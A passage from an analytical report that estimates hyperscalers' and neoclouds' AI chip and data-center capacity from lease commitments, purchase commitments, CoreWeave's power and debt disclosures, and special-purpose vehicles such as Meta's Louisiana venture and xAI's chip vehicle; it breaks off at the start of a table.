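Meta must have signed more than $76.7 billion of leases in the third quarter if any of its older leases began that quarter. Oracle's total rose by only $12 billion in six months. It could have signed few leases, or signed many while landlords were handing over finished buildings, as at Abilene. The value of the leased assets a company takes on in each period, reported in a supplement to the cash flow statement, helps distinguish these cases. That value is discounted, though, so it can't be used directly as the missing term in the equation.

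### Converting dollars into megawatts

The conversion needs the lease term and a yearly rent for each megawatt of IT power:

megawatts = commitment ÷ (yearly rent per megawatt × term in years)

Tenants seldom publish their rent, so analysts usually have to assume one. The Abilene campus gives a rough basis for estimating building rents. The joint venture there came to $15 billion for about 824 megawatts of IT power, or $18.2 million per megawatt. An annual rent of 10% of that cost would be about $1.8 million per megawatt. At 8% it would be about $1.5 million, and at 12% about $2.2 million.

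Rent is much higher when it includes chips. The table below uses an assumed rent of $11.6 million per megawatt per year for a five-year contract. At about 460 GPUs per megawatt, that is roughly $25,000 per GPU per year, or a little under $3 per GPU-hour.

| What $100 billion pays for | Assumed yearly rent per megawatt | Term | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings only | $1.8 million | 15 years | 3.7 GW |
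| Buildings only | $1.8 million | 10 years | 5.6 GW |
| Buildings with chips | $11.6 million | 5 years | 1.7 GW |

The 10-year leases provide more capacity than the 15-year ones because the same money covers fewer years of rent. The five-year contract provides the least capacity but includes about 800,000 GPUs. A tenant with 3.7 gigawatts of empty buildings would need to buy about 1.7 million GPUs to fill them. At $45,000 each, the GPUs would cost about $77 billion, which would appear later in the tenant's capex. The tenant would probably also have to replace them at least once before the leases ended.

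The rent for buildings with chips is the weaker of the two assumptions. GPUs for one megawatt cost about $21 million, or $4.2 million a year over five years. The building adds $1.8 million a year, for a total of $6 million before interest, electricity, staff and profit. At that price, $100 billion would rent 3.3 gigawatts, nearly twice the capacity it would rent at $11.6 million.

The commitment also includes every fixed rent increase over the term. Hudson Labs notes that TeraWulf, another developer, has a 25-year lease with such increases at its Abernathy site in Texas. If rent starts at $1.8 million per megawatt and rises 3% a year, it averages $2.23 million over 15 years. The capacity estimate in the first case then falls from 3.7 to 3.0 gigawatts.

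### Trying the conversion on real commitments

Oracle's lease commitments are the easiest of the five to convert to capacity, because their terms fall in a narrow range and Oracle buys its own equipment. At $1.8 million per megawatt-year, $260 billion over 15 to 19 years implies 7.6 to 9.6 gigawatts, roughly ten times Abilene. Using rents from $1.5 million to $2.2 million widens the range to between 6.2 and 11.6 gigawatts. Oracle's leases also provide power, so its rent may cover more than an ordinary building's, which would make the lower part of the range more likely.

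Meta's July leases run for 18 to 20 years and begin in 2027 and 2028, so $68 billion would rent 1.9 to 2.1 gigawatts. That capacity could hold 840,000 to 1 million GPUs in systems like the GB200.

The formula is unreliable for Meta's whole $355.7 billion commitment because the leases last from just over one year to 30 years, and the filing doesn't give the average. The commitment would cover 6.6 gigawatts of buildings if the average term were 30 years, or 39.5 gigawatts if it were five. Neither extreme is likely, since Meta has both long and short leases. A plausible average of 15 years gives 13.2 gigawatts.

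Microsoft's commitments may include more chips, because it rents GPU capacity from several neoclouds as well as buildings from developers. The $329.1 billion would correspond to 12.2 gigawatts if it were all for 15-year building leases, 10.6 gigawatts if a quarter were for five-year contracts that included chips, and 8.9 gigawatts if half were. Microsoft said it added about a gigawatt in the June 2026 quarter, and at that pace it would add 12.2 gigawatts in about three years. The leases' start dates are spread over seven years, so a total of this size is plausible, but the comparison is too rough to determine the split between building leases and contracts that include chips.

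The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the capacity a company already rents. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft was due to pay $5.0 billion over the following year on its existing finance leases. If all of that was for data center buildings at $1.8 million per megawatt per year, Microsoft was renting 2.8 gigawatts on those leases. This calculation doesn't require guessing the lease term, because it uses one year's payment instead of the total. Amazon's yearly breakdown of payments on leases not yet commenced also avoids that guess, though payments in the early years will be low while buildings are unfinished.

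### Why filings seldom reveal what the rent buys

A company can meet the disclosure rules with a sentence or two covering dozens of sites. BTW Media points out that Meta's filing for June 2026 gives no figures for megawatts, accelerators or data center halls for its leases that have not yet commenced. Tenants have to publish an average remaining term for leases that have begun, but usually give only a range of terms for those that haven't.

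The lease descriptions are also too broad to separate buildings from chips. Microsoft's leases are "primarily" for data centers. Meta's cover data centers, space in shared facilities, network equipment and energy infrastructure, and Alphabet's also include energy. A leased power plant adds to the commitment without adding room for servers. Some of Microsoft's arrangements still depend on contractual conditions, so part of its $329.1 billion may never result in leases that take effect.

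The length of a lease is often the best clue to what it covers. Few tenants would want to rent the same chips for 15 years, so a lease that long is almost certainly for a building or power equipment. Oracle's description of its lease commitments in November 2025 included "cloud capacity arrangements", which could mean rented machines, but the terms were 15 to 19 years, so most of the money is probably not for machines. A five-year lease could be for either a building with a short first term or a building full of GPUs. A commitment of $100 billion would mean 11.1 gigawatts in the first case and 1.7 gigawatts in the second.

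Landlords sometimes disclose lease details that tenants omit. In May 2026, the developer Applied Digital leased 300 megawatts of IT power to a US hyperscaler, according to its annual report, as quoted by Hudson Labs. TeraWulf gives 168 megawatts for Abernathy and names the tenant, Fluidstack. Matching enough of these leases to a tenant's total would let an analyst replace some assumed rents with actual ones. But Applied Digital doesn't name the hyperscaler, and many landlords are private companies that publish no accounts.

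A building lease that has not commenced is evidence of how many chips the company expects to be able to house in a few years, if the landlord finishes on time and power is available. The building has no operating chips yet, and the tenant may not have ordered any, so even a perfect conversion from lease commitments to chip capacity would not count chips in use today.

### Purchase commitments as evidence of future supply

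Purchase commitments cover goods and services that suppliers have not yet delivered, so they give earlier evidence of server purchases than capex does. But the largest buyers include different items in the commitments they report.

| Company | Commitments at September 30, 2026 | Main contents | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Technical infrastructure, parts for inventory, energy and content | Open orders, and the maximum under long contracts whose price or volume can change |
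| Meta | $454.5 billion | Cloud capacity, servers, networking, energy and consumer hardware | Contracts it can't cancel, and only the minimum where amounts can change |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion | Property and equipment | Only the minimum where prices can change; no ordinary orders that it can generally cancel |

Sean warns against adding these totals together. Amazon has a separate $94.8 billion of commitments for energy, digital content and software. Microsoft publishes no total, so its absence from the table doesn't mean it has ordered less.

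Dividing Alphabet's $924.4 billion by $30,000, the middle-case cost per accelerator, gives about 31 million accelerators. If each were as fast as a TPUv7, they would equal about 71 million H100e, more than three times the AI compute that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

Most of the money is for later years or for other things. Contracts with more than a year to run make up $802.1 billion of the total, including supply agreements through 2032 and energy agreements through 2054. The supply agreements reserve manufacturing capacity for Google's own infrastructure and for inventory, so some of the chips may go into TPU systems that Google sells to other companies. Alphabet may also never spend the full amount, because it counts the maximum for contracts whose amounts can vary.

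The $213.4 billion due within 12 months is more useful for estimating chips. It is slightly more than Alphabet's planned capex for all of 2026, although it also covers content and energy. If half of it went on AI servers at $30,000 per accelerator, that half would pay for 3.6 million accelerators. The share and the price are both guesses, and some of those chips would be for customers, but the result is close enough to the 2.9 million estimated from Alphabet's 2026 capex to be plausible for a growing company.

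The same approach would badly underestimate Amazon's future spending. Amazon had committed to $14.0 billion of property and equipment purchases for the last quarter of 2026 and $63.9 billion for 2027. These 15 months of commitments total $77.9 billion, less than its $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Amazon hasn't planned a sharp cut in spending, but much of what it will buy is probably in orders that it can cancel or hasn't placed yet.

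Besides its purchase commitments, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September 2026, nearly twice as much as at the end of 2025. A count of Alphabet's holdings should include those assets but not the undelivered servers in its purchase commitments.

Adding commitments across companies creates another double count. 9fin, a financial news service, put leases not yet commenced and purchase commitments at $2.7 trillion for a group that included Nvidia and the hyperscalers. If Microsoft orders GPUs and Nvidia orders parts to build them, both contracts can count toward that total even though they lead to the same chips. The total may be useful for measuring financial obligations, but it can't be converted into an estimate of hardware.

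Meta's commitments grew from $237.7 billion at the end of March to $454.5 billion six months later. One of the largest components is cloud capacity from other companies, so Meta will use the chips behind it without owning them. It has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of additional cloud capacity over five years. If the provider sells that capacity to someone else, Meta will owe less and won't use the chips.

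## Specialist GPU clouds, whose filings give chip counts or power

The provider in a cloud contract like Meta's is often a neocloud. Listed neoclouds are a good test of the methods described so far, because nearly all their equipment is for AI and their filings sometimes give chip counts, power, debt and revenue for the same date.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, went public in March 2025 and mainly uses Nvidia chips. According to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026), property and equipment made up $46.7 billion of the company's $77.1 billion in assets at the end of June 2026. Another $16.6 billion was the right to use leased property, mostly data centers.

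### Watts per GPU

CoreWeave's prospectus reported more than 250,000 GPUs and more than 360 megawatts of active power at the end of 2024. It also gave figures for the two previous years, which Epoch AI used to work out how much power each GPU needs.

| End of year | GPUs | Active power | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

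The averages include older, less power-hungry chips. Using only the growth during 2024 removes most of their effect:

watts per added GPU = (360 MW − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) = 1,472 W

Epoch AI treats this as the figure for an H100 or H200, because 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 were from the Hopper generation. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* mentions some newer GB200s in the fleet, but too few to change the result much. Rounding also matters little, since the figure would be 1,436 watts if "more than 250,000" meant 255,000.

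An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so over half of the 1,472 watts per GPU goes to the processors, memory, fans and networking around it. Epoch AI checked the figure against the server's rated power of 1,275 watts per GPU. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 1,454 watts, close enough to support Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power. If CoreWeave reported facility power instead, and cooling added 30%, the figure should have been near 1,900 watts.

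### From power to chips in 2025

CoreWeave reported its active power every quarter in 2025 but stopped giving GPU counts. Its active power rose from 360 to 850 megawatts over the year, and the number of chips the extra 490 megawatts supports depends on which GPU models it installed. GB200 and GB300 racks contain B200 and B300 GPUs, each of which the last column below counts as 2.5 H100e.

| GPU | IT power per GPU | GPUs per megawatt | H100e per megawatt |
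|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 W | 679 | 679 |
| B200 | 2,080 W | 481 | 1,200 |
| B300 | 2,258 W | 443 | 1,110 |

The 490 megawatts could have powered 333,000 H100s or 217,000 B300s. To estimate the mix, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the delay before chips entered service fell from three months early in the year to about five weeks by the end. These assumptions give about 247,000 added GPUs. Including its older GPUs, CoreWeave had about 497,000 in service at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e.

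The confidence interval, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, looks too narrow. It allows for errors in the figures for Nvidia's sales, the delay and the power drawn by newer chips, but not for the chance that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips from other customers. CoreWeave may have done so, since it was among the first to deploy both the GB200 and the GB300. If it had used all the new power for B200s, it would have had fewer GPUs but about 838,000 H100e.

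Epoch AI's five-week delay, which rests on the reasoning that CoreWeave would not leave billions of dollars of GPUs idle, is also doubtful. CoreWeave's construction in progress stood at $6.9 billion at the end of September 2025, up $2.8 billion in a quarter, according to Alpha Spread. If half of the $6.9 billion was GPU systems at $45,000 per chip, about 77,000 GPUs were waiting to be switched on, almost two-thirds of the number CoreWeave switched on in the next three months. Fortune (2025) reported that the company blamed a data center developer that was behind schedule, so CoreWeave may have had the hardware but nowhere to run it. A longer delay would mean a slightly older mix of chips.

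Epoch AI also estimates that CoreWeave had bought 79,000 GPUs that it had not yet switched on at the end of 2025. Adding these would bring the total to about 576,000, but Epoch AI gives 520,000. Its inputs support a figure near the lower total. CoreWeave was due to add 145 to 200 megawatts in the next quarter, and five weeks' worth is about 40% of that. This would power 26,000 to 38,000 GPUs, for a total of 523,000 to 535,000. The whole quarter's power would run about 79,000 GPUs, so Epoch AI may not have applied the 40%.

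### Checking the count against revenue

Epoch AI tested its count of CoreWeave's GPUs by estimating how much revenue they should have earned in 2025. It assumed rents of $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a B200 or B300, with customers paying for 80% of the hours. This gave $4.93 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.13 billion in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

The estimate is less reliable than the 4% gap suggests, because the rents and the 80% are both assumptions. Using 90% instead would give $5.55 billion. A high percentage is plausible because most of CoreWeave's customers have take-or-pay contracts, meaning they pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it.

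The same calculation can be tested on 2024, when the number of GPUs is known. If CoreWeave added GPUs evenly through the year, it had about 151,500 on average. At $2 an hour and 80% utilization, they would have brought in $2.12 billion, 11% more than the $1.92 billion CoreWeave reported. An analyst working backward from revenue would have underestimated the number of GPUs by about 10%. The gap may be because CoreWeave added most of its GPUs late in the year.

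Revenue became a less reliable guide to fleet size in 2026 because rents rose. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew 42%, while average active power grew only about 28%. Management told investors that prices went up about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Older GPUs cost customers 30 to 50% more than in the second quarter. Most of these increases would have affected only new and short-term contracts, but an analyst who held rents constant would still have overstated the growth of the fleet.

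### What each GPU cost

Depreciation gives a cost per GPU that doesn't rely on outside price estimates. CoreWeave charged $843 million of depreciation and amortization in 2024 on its servers, networking equipment and internally developed software. Multiplying that by the six-year useful life gives an average original cost of about $5.1 billion during the year. Dividing by 151,500 GPUs gives $33,400 per GPU, including the rest of the server and the network.

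In 2025, the charge was about $2.3 billion, which implies equipment costing $13.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet averaged roughly 335,000 GPUs, so the cost per GPU rose to about $41,000. An increase makes sense because the newer systems are more expensive.

Both results are close to the $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave. They don't fit The Next Platform's estimate that turning the 250,000 GPUs into systems cost about $15 billion, or $60,000 per GPU. At that price, depreciation in 2024 would have been about $1.5 billion, unless most of the GPUs arrived near the end of the year.

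### The capex method on CoreWeave

CoreWeave's power figures also provide a test of the capex formula, because they give a separate estimate of how many chips the company switched on. The capex estimates in the table assume that 90% of capex went on AI systems, since CoreWeave leases most of its buildings, and that each GPU cost $40,000 to $50,000. For 2026, the power column assumes that all the new chips were B200s or B300s.

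| Period | Spending | GPUs bought, from capex | GPUs switched on, from power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion, midpoint of November guidance | 234,000–293,000 | 247,000 |
| January to September 2026 | $23.6 billion paid in cash | 424,000–530,000 | 376,000–409,000 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.4 billion paid in cash | 170,000–212,000 | 89,000–96,000 |
| July to September 2026 | $14.5 billion of reported capex | 261,000–326,000 | 89,000–96,000 |
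| All of 2026 | $38 billion, midpoint of guidance | 684,000–855,000 | 443,000–481,000 |

The capex method works well for 2025, but only with the guidance CoreWeave gave in November. Three months earlier, the company expected to spend $20 billion to $23 billion, according to Fortune. The midpoint of that range would have led to an estimate of 387,000 to 484,000 GPUs, at least 50% too high.

This method is least accurate over a single quarter. CoreWeave added only about 200 megawatts of active power between July and September 2026 but brought deliveries forward, so much of the equipment it bought was probably not running by the end of September. Reported capex includes some of that equipment even before CoreWeave has paid for it.

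CoreWeave's headline capex can also be too low. It was $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but construction in progress alone rose by $2.8 billion that quarter. The headline figure must have left out some equipment already recorded as an asset, either because the equipment was not yet in service or because CoreWeave had not paid for it.

CoreWeave's guidance for all of 2026 implies an even larger backlog of idle hardware. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports planned capex of $37 billion to $39 billion. The company still expects just over 1.85 gigawatts of active power at the end of the year, a gigawatt more than a year earlier. If both forecasts are right, it will have bought at least 200,000 more GPUs in 2026 than it switched on, unless it spends a much larger share of its capex on buildings and power equipment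 than before.

### Contracted, connected and active power

Companies and reporters use several measures of power that differ by a factor of two or more. Contracted power is what a company has secured through leases and other agreements, sometimes at sites with no building. Connected power has reached the site, through the grid or on-site generators, but the data halls may still be empty. Active power supports data centers in operation and is the only reasonable basis for counting running chips, though a newly opened hall may not be full.

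| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 360 MW | 1.3 GW | 28% |
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| December 2025 | 850 MW | 3.1 GW | 27% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 37% |

CoreWeave reported the figures itself. Those for September 2025 come from its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and Global Data Center Hub collected the latest ones.

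CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September 2026 implies about 870,000 to 910,000 GPUs, or 1.7 million to 1.8 million H100e. The estimate assumes that CoreWeave has retired no GPUs since the end of 2025. It also ignores Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, the first of which CoreWeave brought online in the third quarter. Using the 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power by mistake would give more than 2.1 million GPUs.

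Contracted power can't be used as a forecast for the next year either. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power, over four times the active power it added. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its total contracted power is outside the United States, including in India and Indonesia, where Global Data Center Hub expects getting grid connections and permits on time to be harder than securing the contracts.

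A GPU cloud's landlord can also disclose the same megawatts. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that converts its sites for AI, was to provide 590 of the 1,300 megawatts that CoreWeave had under contract at the end of 2024, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets*.

### Testing the assumed rents

Analysts have to assume a building rent when they convert lease commitments into megawatts, and CoreWeave's leases offer a rare way to check that assumption. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had signed a 16-year lease on a site with 393 megawatts of power, for total rent of $13.5 billion to $14.4 billion. That is $2.1 million to $2.3 million per megawatt per year, compared with the $1.8 million derived from the cost of Abilene. The rent may be higher because it depends on what the landlord spends on construction.

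CoreWeave's remaining leases fit the lower figure better. It had $38.5 billion of other commitments on leases that had not started, with terms of five to 17 years. At $1.8 million per megawatt a year and an average term of 15 years, these would provide about 1.4 gigawatts. CoreWeave also had 378 megawatts under leases whose rent was too uncertain to include. Adding those and the 393-megawatt site brings the total to about 2.2 gigawatts, almost exactly the gap between its contracted and active power at the time.

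A shorter average term of 12 years would raise the estimate to 2.6 gigawatts, which is 13% too high. Some of the gap may also be power at sites CoreWeave owns, or in buildings whose leases had begun but whose halls were not ready.

CoreWeave's revenue provides a check on the rent assumed earlier for buildings with chips included. Its active power averaged about 520 megawatts in 2025, so its revenue was $9.8 million per megawatt that year. The earlier conversion used $11.6 million, which now looks too high for a large customer on a long contract. At CoreWeave's rate, $100 billion spent over five years would rent 2.0 gigawatts instead of 1.7.

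### Loans secured on GPUs

CoreWeave finances much of its hardware with delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a sum and the borrower takes it in stages. The loans are secured on customers' contracted payments and on the equipment itself. If a loan pays for a known share of the hardware, its size gives a chip count:

GPUs = loan ÷ (share of cost financed × cost per GPU)

In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave took out a $3.1 billion loan of this kind. If the loan covers 75% of the cost of systems at $50,000 per GPU, those systems contain about 83,000 GPUs. The 75% is an assumption, and the estimate would be about 103,000 GPUs at 60% or 69,000 at 90%.

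When CoreWeave was smaller, its total debt gave a fair estimate of the size of its GPU fleet. By the end of 2024, the company had raised $12.9 billion of debt commitments and had not yet drawn $4.4 billion of its secured facilities. The remaining $8.5 billion works out to $34,000 per GPU, very close to the cost implied by depreciation.

By September 2026, CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt, or about $53,000 per GPU in service. Part of the increase came from more expensive chips and from hardware that was not yet running. But the company had also raised more than $10 billion of unsecured debt and convertible bonds in the second quarter, and that money is not tied to particular GPUs.

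Customers are becoming another source of finance. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over three months, some of it for infrastructure already running. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts that most of the capital the company needs in 2027 will come from customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. An estimate based on loans would miss any chips bought with this money.

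### Customers and a newer filing

Neoclouds' filings can also show who will use the chips. CoreWeave reported that no customer accounted for more than 35% of its revenue backlog at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier. Backlog is money customers have agreed to pay in the future, so these percentages are a poor guide to who was using the GPUs at the time.

The rule on naming large customers, by contrast, is based on past revenue. A company listed in the US has to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of a year's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, points out that this test doesn't count the size of multi-year commitments. A developer could sign a contract for billions of dollars of GPUs and stay below the threshold until the machines are running.

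Nscale, a neocloud that filed to go public in September 2026, had revenue of only $33 million in 2025 but contracts worth $103.4 billion at the end of August 2026. Anthropic had agreed to pay it up to $44.6 billion and Microsoft up to $43.8 billion, together about 85% of the total.

Only $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion in contract value was active. At CoreWeave's annual revenue of $9.8 million per megawatt, and assuming five-year contracts, the active part would correspond to about 53 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 GPUs. The full contract value would correspond to 2.1 gigawatts and nearly a million GPUs, so using it to estimate current capacity would give a figure 40 times too high.

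### Applying the ratios to a hyperscaler

The cost per GPU is probably the most useful number to carry over from neoclouds to hyperscalers, because both buy similar Nvidia systems. Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less, so CoreWeave's $33,400 for 2024 suggests about $31,000 for Meta. The earlier estimate of Meta's purchases that year assumed $35,000. Using $31,000 instead raises the estimate from 308,000–380,000 accelerators to 348,000–429,000. The share of Meta's server spending that went on AI is still a guess, and it can't be estimated from CoreWeave's accounts.

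Watts per GPU also carry over well to hyperscalers for the same server model, but a hyperscaler's megawatts need more adjustment than a neocloud's. A gigawatt of IT power used entirely for GB200 or GB300 systems can run about 460,000 GPUs. If the gigawatt is instead facility power, with overhead adding 30% to the IT load, and a quarter of the IT power runs ordinary servers, it can run about 266,000.

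H100e per megawatt is less reliable, even between two companies that use only Nvidia chips, because it depends on the age of the fleet. CoreWeave had about 920 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supported its CoreWeave estimate by comparing this with the Abilene campus, which it put at a similar 864 per megawatt in March 2026. But GB200s should provide about 1,200 per megawatt, so Abilene's low figure suggests that some of its power was not yet running chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene in November 2026 imply about 1,240. Applying this later ratio to CoreWeave would have given over a million H100e, a third more than Epoch AI's count.

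The ratio is even less suitable for Google. Based on Anthropic's order, one gigawatt would hold about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 1,380 H100e per megawatt. Applying CoreWeave's ratio of 920 H100e per megawatt would underestimate the compute at a new TPU site by a third.

Revenue per GPU is the hardest ratio to transfer. Microsoft and Amazon rent out accelerators, but they also use them for their own products and don't report GPU rental revenue separately. Meta has used nearly all of its accelerators itself, so it has little rental income to compare with its chip count.

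## Special-purpose vehicles and chips held off the balance sheet

CoreWeave reports its GPUs and the loans secured on them in its own accounts. A company with stronger credit can instead rent the building or the chips from a special-purpose vehicle that owns them and borrows against them. According to *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, such structures let hyperscalers expand without raising the debt ratios that their credit ratings depend on.

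How a vehicle affects a chip count depends on what it owns. Meta's venture in Louisiana will own buildings, while a vehicle set up for xAI in 2025 buys chips. Amazon has considered selling chips to a similar vehicle. Nvidia and Broadcom have guaranteed other companies' obligations, which shifts risk but does not change who owns the chips.

### When a company has to consolidate a vehicle

A company normally consolidates another if it holds most of the votes. That rule works badly for an SPV, which often has no employees and has most of its decisions settled in advance by contract. US accounting rules therefore have a separate test for "variable interest entities" (VIEs). An entity is usually a VIE if its shareholders have put in too little money to absorb its likely losses, or if they lack the control that shareholders normally have. Equity below 10% of the entity's assets is presumed to be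 too little.

A company must consolidate a VIE if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Power:** it directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- **Gains and losses:** it has to absorb losses, or can receive gains, that could be significant to the entity.

Suppose a vehicle buys $10 billion of chips, using $1 billion from an investment fund and $9 billion from bonds. It leases the chips to an AI developer for three years, and the developer guarantees that they will be worth at least $4 billion when the lease ends. If they sell for $2.5 billion, the developer pays the $1.5 billion difference.

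The developer owns no shares but clearly bears significant losses, so whether it consolidates the vehicle depends on who has power over it. If the developer decides who rents the chips next and when to sell them, it consolidates the vehicle and reports all $10 billion of chips and $9 billion of debt as its own. If the fund makes those decisions, the developer doesn't consolidate it. The chips and the programs they run are the same in both cases. If unrelated parties share power and none can act alone, it is possible that nobody consolidates the vehicle.

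A company that leases assets from a vehicle it doesn't consolidate still records the lease. For an operating lease, the recorded amount is often much smaller than the asset's cost, because it covers only the rent for the lease term. Companies also have to describe their significant dealings with VIEs they don't consolidate and disclose the most they could lose from them.

### Meta's Louisiana venture moves buildings

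Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of a venture to build Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta would own the other 20%. The partners' budget of about $27 billion covered buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not AI servers.

Meta will rent the campus under operating leases that begin in 2029. Its filings, as quoted by Gonzales and Drake, put the initial commitment at $12.3 billion for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta has also given a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends:

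guarantee payment = agreed value − market value, if the result is positive

Meta's guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. The agreed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the agreed value was $25 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion, it would owe up to the $10 billion difference. The guarantee protects the lenders, who could not recover their money from four years of rent.

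The guarantee makes it hard to argue that Meta bears no significant losses, so its decision not to consolidate must depend on the power condition. The argument for consolidation is that the campus is being built for Meta, and its value will depend heavily on whether Meta renews. The argument against is that a tenant's right to leave does not give it control over financing the campus, selling it or finding another tenant. Which argument is stronger depends on the venture's contracts and on which of these activities matters most.

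Meta hasn't recorded a liability for the guarantee either. Companies usually record a guarantee at fair value when they give it, but a tenant's guarantee within a lease is an exception. Under US accounting rules, Meta has to record a liability only if a payment is probable, and it would owe a payment only if it left the campus and the campus was worth less than the agreed value.

Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance it will renew its lease. Renewal is then not "reasonably certain", so Meta leaves the later rent out of its lease liability. A 40% chance of leaving is not "probable" either, so Meta records nothing for the guarantee. Yet Meta will either renew and pay more rent, or leave and face a possible guarantee payment. Gonzales and Drake say they may adjust Moody's measure of Meta's debt to account for this.

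The guarantee's starting value of $28 billion is close to the construction cost, so it can be used to estimate the size of the campus. The Abilene campus cost about $18.2 million per megawatt of IT power to build, and at that cost $28 billion would build about 1.5 gigawatts. The rent of about $3.1 billion a year implies 1.7 gigawatts at the $1.8 million per megawatt assumed earlier for building rents. The two estimates are not independent, because the $1.8 million figure assumes landlords charge 10% of the construction cost each year. Meta's yearly rent is 11% of the guarantee's starting value, which provides a check on that assumption.

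A guide from Cleary Gottlieb gives a lower construction cost of $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, which would put the campus at 2.0 to 3.5 gigawatts. Cleary Gottlieb doesn't specify whether these are megawatts of IT power or facility power. If they are facility power and overhead adds 30%, the upper figure equals $18.2 million per megawatt of IT power, the same as at Abilene.

A campus of 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts could hold roughly 700,000 to 800,000 GPUs in systems like the GB200. At $45,000 each, they would cost $31 billion to $36 billion, more than the buildings. If Meta buys those chips itself, they will appear in its capex and then in its property note, although the venture owns the buildings. By 2029 Meta will probably install newer chips that draw more power, so it will need fewer to fill the campus.

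The venture therefore removes very little hardware from a chip count. But, like Oracle's building leases, it lets a larger share of capex go to servers, so an analyst who keeps using Meta's old equipment share will underestimate the number of chips.

### Vehicles that own chips

In a sale and leaseback of chips, or when a special-purpose vehicle buys them from the start, the company using the chips doesn't own them. A count based on that company's capex or property note can therefore be wrong.

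Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging a $20 billion vehicle to buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for five years. The plan included up to $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion of equity, of which Nvidia would provide up to $2 billion. At $45,000 to $50,000 per GPU, $20 billion would buy 400,000 to 444,000 GPUs.

The first purchase was much smaller than the planned $20 billion. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for the vehicle, Valor Compute Infrastructure, to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including GB200 GPUs. If all $5.4 billion went on GB200 systems, it paid for 108,000 to 120,000 GPUs, or 270,000 to 300,000 H100e. An estimate that treated the planned $20 billion as already spent would have been nearly four times as high.

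xAI doesn't pay for chips that the vehicle buys, so a count based on xAI's capex would miss them. If xAI treats the contract as an operating lease and doesn't consolidate the vehicle, the chips also stay out of its property note. Nvidia's revenue still includes the sale.

Amazon's plan differs because Amazon already has the chips. At the start of October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was in talks with investors about moving about $8 billion of Grace Blackwell chips into a special-purpose vehicle and leasing them back. KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*, which carries a Reuters summary, reports that Amazon had bought some of the chips and leased others. The chips were in more than a dozen data centers across five US states.

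IT之家's *消息称亚马逊考虑剥离并回租80亿美元英伟达Grace Blackwell AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the vehicle was likely to get an investment-grade credit rating. KSL puts the equity on offer at up to 10%, which could be read as leaving Amazon with the rest. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, states more clearly that equity would provide no more than 10% of the funding and that outside investors would buy all of that equity, leaving Amazon with no stake.

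Amazon might have to consolidate the vehicle even if it gave up the equity. With so little equity, the vehicle would probably be a variable interest entity (VIE), so consolidation would depend on who decided what happened to the chips after the lease and on whether Amazon guaranteed their value.

Amazon seems not to have completed the deal, since no news of a closing had appeared by early December. It raised money another way on December 1, pricing $13 billion of convertible bonds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Those bonds are Amazon's own debt, so they don't move any chips off its balance sheet.

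### How many chips $8 billion would move

Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*, converts the $8 billion into 114,000 to 133,000 chips, using the cloud company Modal's estimate that a Grace Blackwell chip costs $60,000 to $70,000. But each of these units contains two GPUs and a CPU, so the deal would involve 229,000 to 267,000 GPUs at that price.

The price may also be too low. It works out to $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. A complete GB200 rack, including networking, costs a hyperscaler about $45,000 to $50,000 per GPU. The table shows how the count changes.

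| Price assumed | Two-GPU units | Single GPUs | H100e |
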